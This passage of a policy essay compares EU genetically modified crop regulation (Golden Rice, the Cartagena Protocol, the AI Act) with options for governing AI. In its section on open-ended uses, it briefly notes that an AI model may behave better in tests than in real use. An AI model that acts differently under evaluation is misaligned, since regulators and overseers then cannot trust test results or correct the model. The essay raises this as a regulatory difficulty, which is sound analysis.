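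The EU's own loss from not planting these crops has therefore probably been modest. Hansen and Wingender find that most of the forgone output is in poorer countries, and sub-Saharan Africa loses the most relative to the size of its economy.

### Golden Rice

Critics of GMO law most often cite Golden Rice, which scientists engineered to contain beta-carotene. The body turns this into vitamin A, and a lack of vitamin A can blind or kill children. In a 2014 paper, the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life because of a decade of delay in introducing the rice.

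Wesseler and Zilberman also used the delay to estimate the costs India perceived. A government facing an uncertain and irreversible decision has some reason to wait for more information, but the more good the product would do, the larger the perceived costs must be to justify waiting. They calculated that India must have perceived costs of at least $199 million a year. They read this figure as a measure of the opposition's power; it isn't an estimate of any harm the rice would do.

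Both results assume that the rice could have been in use from 2002. Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) defend that date in *Golden Rice* as what experienced breeders expected at the time. It looks too early, because the version scientists announced in 2000 contained little beta-carotene and a much richer one appeared only in 2005. Field trials in the Philippines later showed that the leading line yielded less than local varieties, and around 2014 the International Rice Research Institute turned to a different one. Indian breeders found that the inserted DNA in the abandoned line had disrupted a gene the plant needs for normal growth.

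Wesseler and Zilberman reply that regulation made the breeding slow. Regulators approve one "event" at a time, meaning one insertion of the new genes at one place in the genome. Because each approval is expensive, the developers had to commit to a single event and cross it into local varieties instead of testing many in parallel. This is a good point, and with cheaper approvals the developers might well have dropped the bad line sooner. But it makes regulation one of several causes of the delay, and nobody has worked out how many years each caused. The figure of 1.4 million counts the whole decade as approval delay.

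The cause of the more recent delay is clearer. Philippine regulators permitted commercial growing in July 2021. The country's Court of Appeals revoked the permit in April 2024, according to PhilRice, the state institute that developed the local variety. The petitioners included Greenpeace Southeast Asia and Masipag, a network of farmers and scientists, and the court cited a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the effects, Bautista reported in the *Inquirer*. No new crop could meet that standard. PhilRice appealed, but in December 2025 the Supreme Court was still reviewing the case and the order remained in force, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025).

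The Philippines grows GM maize on 741,000 hectares. In April 2026 it approved a GM rice with extra iron and zinc, according to ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026), an account of a workshop for judges that ISAAA ran with the industry group CropLife Philippines. So Philippine regulators do approve GM crops. They had also granted a permit for Golden Rice, but a lawsuit over that permit stopped it.

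### The Protocol and the trade dispute

Ludlow and colleagues call the Cartagena Protocol one of the biggest barriers to biotechnology, especially for countries short of food. They object most to the article on socio-economic considerations, because many of these can't be assessed without methods and data that nobody has. As evidence, they cite a count of 55 countries in which 19 of the 49 parties to the treaty grow GM crops, compared with five of the six non-parties.

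They concede that this is "not a proof of causality", and the causation could easily run the other way. The United States, Canada and Argentina were large exporters of GM crops before the treaty existed, which gave them a reason to stay out. Brazil joined, yet it has the world's second-largest area of GM crops. Kenya was a party both when it banned GM crops and when it lifted the ban in 2022.

Two other parts of their argument are weak. They write that the EU's share of world agricultural research spending fell from a third in 1995 to under 8 percent in 2014, but the source they cite is an industry page about chemical pesticides. They also praise Honduras as a treaty member with a working system that approves valuable crops, but Hansen and Wingender classify it as having a de facto ban because it allows GM maize only in parts of three of its 18 regions.

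Supporters of the Protocol answer that it gave poorer states a legal basis for deciding on imports at all, along with shared information and help drafting laws. The national reports that parties filed during the 2010s partly support this. Only about half of those parties said they had fully put in place the laws and procedures the treaty requires, and many had never decided on an import under advance informed agreement. This suggests a narrower criticism than the one Ludlow and colleagues make. Where the office that should give consent barely functions, the rule that silence is not consent also keeps out seeds that farmers might want.

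The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the EU's moratorium on GMO approvals at the World Trade Organization in 2003. In 2006 a panel ruled that the EU had caused "undue delay" by suspending approvals between 1999 and 2003. It also found that six member states had banned EU-approved crops without a proper risk assessment. The panel did not rule on whether GM food is safe or whether the EU's approval law was legal, and it declined to apply the Protocol because the complaining countries had not joined it. The ruling changed little, because approvals had already resumed and the 2015 opt-out later gave national planting bans a legal basis.

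### Safety, insects and weeds

The health record of approved GM crops is good. The US National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016) assessed more than 900 publications and found no credible evidence that GM food is less safe than other food. It also compared disease trends in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten GM food for two decades, with trends in western Europe, where people had eaten little, and found no differences attributable to GM food. This comparison is rough and could miss a small effect. The EU came to a similar view after funding about 130 research projects over 25 years.

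Someone who favours strict rules can reply that these are the crops that passed the tests. Prevented harm can't be observed, so a clean record could mean either that the technology is safe or that the rules kept harmful crops off the market. Testing is known to have stopped at least one risky product. In the 1990s the seed company Pioneer put a Brazil nut gene into soybean to improve it as animal feed, then dropped the product after tests showed that the beans could trigger reactions in people with nut allergies. But this happened in the United States, which has no GMO statute, and the test was a fairly obvious one. The case supports testing before sale much more than it supports the further layers of the EU system. The North American comparison is the best evidence available on those layers, and it suggests that they prevented little or no harm to health.

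One ecological problem was that insects evolved resistance to the toxins in insect-resistant crops. Inf'OGM reports that scientists detected resistance in 43 of the 73 cases they reviewed in 2023. In that review, by Tabashnik and colleagues, resistance had made the crop less effective in only 26 of the 43 cases, and the other 17 were early warnings. American regulators had required farmers to plant some ordinary maize or cotton nearby so that susceptible insects would survive and breed with resistant ones. This slowed resistance where farmers planted enough of the ordinary crop.

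Regulation failed more seriously on weeds. Many American farmers relied on a single weedkiller, glyphosate, year after year, and resistant weeds spread. Seed companies then sold crops that tolerate an older weedkiller, dicamba, which drifts onto neighbouring fields and damages crops without the trait. Some farmers seem to have bought the new seed partly to protect their crops from their neighbours' dicamba. The EU avoided these particular problems because its farmers grow no herbicide-tolerant GM crops. A limit on how often farmers spray the same weedkiller would have addressed resistance more directly and also covered herbicide-tolerant plants from conventional breeding.

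### Whether strict rules earned trust

Early defenders of strict rules argued that the rules would help the public accept the technology, according to a review by CAST, an American council of agricultural scientists. In the EU that did not happen, at least not for a long time. In the 2010 Eurobarometer survey, six years after the stricter laws took full effect, 66 percent of respondents were worried about GMOs in food, slightly more than in 2005. In 2019, 27 percent named GM ingredients among their main food concerns, but the question had changed, so the two figures aren't comparable. Even if worry did fall, the reason may be that people rarely see GM food in shops.

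There is better evidence that labels reduce opposition to GM food. Vermont required them from July 2016, and Kolodinsky and Lusk compared surveys from before and after that date in Vermont and the rest of the United States. Opposition to GM food fell by 19 percent in Vermont relative to the rest of the country. This is stronger evidence than the finding that people in places with compulsory labels are more critical of GM food, because it tracks opinion over time and includes a comparison group. But Vermont is one small state, and a federal law overrode its rule within weeks. European shoppers have had little chance to get used to the labels, because most supermarkets chose to stock almost nothing that needed one.

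### Rules or public opinion

It is hard to blame the rules for Europe's lack of GM crops, mainly because supermarkets and shoppers might have kept them out under any law. American experience suggests that buyers can keep a crop off the market. Monsanto began selling an insect-resistant GM potato in the United States in the mid-1990s, with full approval, but withdrew it in 2001 after large buyers, including McDonald's, turned away from it. In 2004 it shelved a GM wheat because growers feared losing customers abroad.

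In the EU, feed and food go through the same authorisation, yet GM feed sells in huge volumes and GM food hardly sells at all. Authorisation alone therefore doesn't explain the difference. The most likely reason is that meat from animals raised on GM feed needs no label, so consumers never face the choice. It is also hard to tell how much regulation influences company decisions. An article in Policy Options blames regulatory delay for the German company BASF's decision in 2012 to move its plant science division to the United States, after a 13-year wait for approval of a GM potato. But BASF's own announcement cited a lack of acceptance among consumers, farmers and politicians.

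Yet the rules themselves had an effect, partly because of how long the process took. Hansen and Wingender describe how the slow European process gave campaigners time to organise, and cite a supporting comparison from Latin America. Bolivia and Colombia let developers run risk assessments and field trials at the same time, and approved GM crops before opposition arrived from Europe. Peru required developers to complete one before starting the other, and the attempt to introduce GM crops there failed.

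Planting in the EU is the other area where law probably made a difference. Most maize is fed to animals, so consumer distrust would have been a weaker obstacle, and Spanish farmers readily planted the GM maize MON 810 where their government allowed it. European demand also affects policy outside the EU. Mexico permitted GM soybean in 2012 but soon withdrew permission because its beekeepers feared for their honey exports to the EU.

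## How AI differs from genetically modified crops, and which differences matter

Most differences between AI and GM crops are irrelevant to policy. A difference matters if using GMO law as a template, a warning or a lesson about trust depends on the two technologies being alike in that respect.

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the American research organisation RAND, compares AI with genetic engineering and three other technologies. In both AI and genetic engineering, private companies lead development, and researchers themselves often warn of the risks. But genetic engineers nearly always work with physical things, such as cell cultures, which existing laws help to control. They also broadly agreed that the risks of their work were real, while AI researchers disagree about whether AI's are.

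Vermeer's discussion of genetic engineering is mainly about the research moratorium of the 1970s, when biologists voluntarily stopped some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed that the work could resume under restrictions. Vermeer also discusses later calls for a moratorium on editing human embryos, but he doesn't discuss GM crops or the Cartagena Protocol. He concludes that a moratorium on AI research would probably fail without agreement on the risks, and notes that many signatories of a 2023 call for a pause ignored it themselves. This is good evidence about voluntary restraint but weaker evidence about import controls, because a state can refuse a seed shipment under the Protocol even if the exporter disagrees about the risk.

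### Borders

Customs officers can stop a sack of seed, but people can use an AI model over the internet or download a copy, which weakens the argument for the template. Vermeer's account of encryption shows how export controls can fail. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption for about two decades. This probably slowed its spread, but determined users abroad still got it, and some evidence suggests that American software companies lost sales.

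Until a model's weights are published online, a government still has some power over the model because it can order the developer to stop serving local customers. A developer that wants revenue from those customers will usually obey.

Checks on chips and data centres might partly substitute for checks on crops at ports. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, ask whether frontier AI could have an approval system like that of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They point out that training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the company supplying it could notice, which would give regulators a way to detect unreported projects. But better algorithms reduce the computing power that training requires, and people can improve an existing model without training a new one. Developers could also move to countries with looser rules.

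The Protocol lets the importing country decide, whereas checks on data centres, even if they worked, would give more power to countries that make the chips or host the data centres. Kenya would have to trust those countries' inspectors. A treaty based on such checks would be more like nuclear non-proliferation, which Vermeer considers a possible model for AI that is dangerous, expensive and dependent on hardware that governments can monitor.

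### Open-ended uses and fast change

A GM maize variety usually has a few added traits and a close unmodified relative to compare it with. A general-purpose AI model has no fixed list of uses, which makes it a poor fit for approval regulation, defined by Carpenter and Ezell as compulsory testing combined with a regulator's power to block the product. Approval suits drugs because a drug is a fixed molecule, regulators know most of what can go wrong, and trials can measure how often it does.

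With AI, even the product is hard to define, because a customer can train a model further or connect it to new tools. Test results for the original may not apply to the altered version. A model may behave better in tests than in use. Testers also tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. They think these problems could become manageable, since drug regulation took most of a century to develop.

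*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang and Barocas, 2025) favours regulating uses and their effects. It argues that rules for general-purpose models tend to rely on technical features, such as the computing power used in training, which are easy to measure but are often poor indicators of harm. This supports the advice of those who see GMO regulation as a warning, which is to regulate particular uses. That approach works well for hiring or lending, where an employer or bank has to answer to a regulator. It works less well when someone uses a model to help make a weapon, because that person will not apply for permission. AI's open-ended uses therefore weaken the case for licensing a model as safe in general, but regulators could still require developers to test for a few specific dangers before release.

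The speed of AI development is a problem whether GMO regulation is treated as a template or a warning. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent with the standard test setup and 100 percent with one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). One test doesn't measure how useful or dangerous a model is, but at this pace a review of almost five years, the EU average for GM crops, would be too slow to be useful. Waiting for experience has a similar flaw, because experience with March's models may be a poor guide to November's.

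### Experts, users and rivals

Scientific bodies found approved GM food as safe as other food, whereas some of the gravest warnings about AI come from the people who build it. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In September 2026 the center's newsletter *AISN #81* reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, though he judged current models low-risk.

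This weakens the warning, which is persuasive in large part because GM crops have a good safety record. It also weakens the comparison behind the lesson about trust, because the public feared GM crops while most experts thought them safe. Experts can be wrong. In the 1970s, biologists worried that modified microbes might cause cancer in people, and they worried less as they gained experience. Vermeer adds that accounts of an AI catastrophe are less detailed than scenarios of nuclear war were. But the biologists began with small laboratory experiments, while AI companies are already selling their product to the public.

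GM crops offered European shoppers very little, so supermarkets could remove GM ingredients without most customers noticing a loss. People would notice if their AI assistant disappeared, and OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. A consumer boycott like the one against GM food therefore seems less likely for AI, which weakens one part of the lesson about trust. Popularity may not prevent strict laws, however, since almost everyone uses cars and most people still accept driving tests and crash standards.

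Finally, AI matters far more to military and geopolitical power than GM crops do. Vermeer classes AI as a dual-use technology, with both civilian and military uses, but does not class genetic engineering in the 1970s that way. Europe could give up planting GM crops at modest cost because it could still import GM feed. A government that slows its own AI companies may fear depending on a rival for something its army needs, so it has less reason to accept a common rule. This difference weakens the template more than any other, except perhaps the difficulty of stopping copies at a border. It also makes a long freeze like Europe's on planting less likely, which weakens the warning somewhat.

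### Taking a release back

Some releases of GM plants are very hard to undo because plants reproduce. A GM grass meant for golf courses escaped from American field trials in the 2000s and has not been eradicated despite efforts to remove it. Maize is easier to withdraw because it rarely survives without farmers. In 2000 StarLink, a GM maize approved in the United States only as animal feed, turned up in taco shells. A buyback and years of testing largely removed it from the food supply.

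An AI model can be easier or harder to recall than a genetically modified crop, depending on how it is released. A company can switch off a model on its own servers within minutes, faster than any seed recall, though that won't undo harm the model has already done. Nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded. The copies don't reproduce by themselves, and they lose commercial value as better models appear, but a model that can help someone make a weapon stays just as capable of it. The case for approval before release is therefore much stronger for published weights than for a hosted model.

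Even an unreleased model can be dangerous. A drug that fails its trials can usually sit on a shelf without much risk, as Carpenter and Ezell observe, but someone could steal a model's weights and use them. This is an argument for regulating AI development as well as release, much as Australia's gene technology law regulates laboratory work.

### The AI Act and GMO authorisation

The EU's AI Act works quite differently from its GMO law, although critics sometimes treat it as a repeat. The Act has four levels of risk. It bans some uses, sets detailed duties for high-risk systems, requires disclosure for a third group and leaves the rest mostly alone. Meyers (2025), in *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, expects most AI applications to face very few duties. Companies can often judge for themselves how to comply, or follow an official technical standard and be presumed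 to comply. Some high-risk systems need an outside assessment. Even then, the developer has to reduce risks to an acceptable level, whereas a company applying to sell a GM food must show that the food has no adverse effects.

The Act's separate duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, those that could cause large-scale harm, but they don't need the Commission's approval to release a model. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and evaluate models, including their source code (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The Commission can also evaluate models before release, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It may ask a developer to restrict,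 withdraw or recall a model (European Commission, *Article 93*), and fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

The biggest difference is that a genetically modified crop can't be grown in the EU until regulators approve it, while under the AI Act a model stays on the market unless the Commission acts. Pioneer's maize 1507 stayed out of European fields for years because nobody would take the final decision. A similar delay under the AI Act would leave the public exposed instead of holding up the developer. This makes staffing important, and Christoph calls the AI Office significantly under-resourced for its task.

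So far the office has used its powers cautiously. It prefers to begin with technical discussions, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. By late November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

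The EU has already postponed much of the rest. According to the amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline since updated, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first of the standards for high-risk systems appeared only in October 2026. Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. Those for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The amending law also bans AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

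These changes are some evidence against the claim that early rules are hard to undo. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, an early draft of the analysis with Ezell, suggested that AI policies might be easier to reverse than policies in other areas. The EU amended the AI Act two years after publishing it, but took eight years to change its law on gene-edited plants after the court ruling. Still, most of the relief consists of later deadlines. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has only given itself more time. Critics also disagree about what needs fixing. Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper supported by the technology industry association CCIA Europe, objects that the Act doesn't weigh benefits against risks. The same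 objection applies to EFSA's GMO reviews, which assess only risks.

### When a delay is worth its cost

A simple calculation shows how the differences between AI and crops can change the right policy. Delaying a technology pays if

p × r × L > D

where p is the probability of a catastrophe without the delay, r is the share of that risk the delay removes, L is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and D is the cost of the delay. The numbers that follow are purely illustrative.

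Suppose D is 10, r is 0.2 and L is 1,000, with D and L in the same units. The delay then prevents an expected loss of 200 times p, so it is worthwhile only if p is above 5 percent. If L is 100,000, perhaps because the catastrophe would also prevent future generations from existing, the threshold falls to 0.05 percent, or one in 2,000. If L is still 1,000 but states outside the agreement carry on, halving r to 0.1, the threshold rises to 10 percent.

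The same rule can therefore be right for AI even if it is wrong for crops. Hardly any scientist would put the chance of catastrophe from an approved maize variety near 5 percent, so a delay would not be worthwhile for crops. Someone who shares Hubinger's estimate for AI would find a delay worthwhile with the same D, r and L.

Someone can also support precaution for GM crops and oppose a national pause on AI without contradiction. Suppose a rich country can keep out a new crop at a cost of 1, removing 90 percent of the risk of a loss of 100. Delay is worthwhile if p, the probability of the loss, is above about 1.1 percent. Suppose that delaying AI has a cost of 100 because so many people benefit from it, and removes only 2 percent of the risk of a loss of 1,000 because rivals continue developing it. The threshold is then 500 percent, so no probability could justify the delay.

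The formula requires a value for the probability p, and Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can assign reliable probabilities to many of the harms from AI. The result is also very sensitive to the loss L. If L is large enough, even a tiny probability justifies almost any delay, so people who disagree about the value of future generations will disagree about the policy even if they agree on all the facts. Carpenter and Ezell warn regulators against adopting the strictest rule just because someone can imagine the end of the world.

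D does not show who bears the burden, which for bans on GM crops fell mostly on poorer countries. r could be negative if careful developers stop and careless ones take the lead. r also depends on what people do with the extra time. A year in which researchers learn how to test models properly could remove far more risk than a year in which companies only wait.
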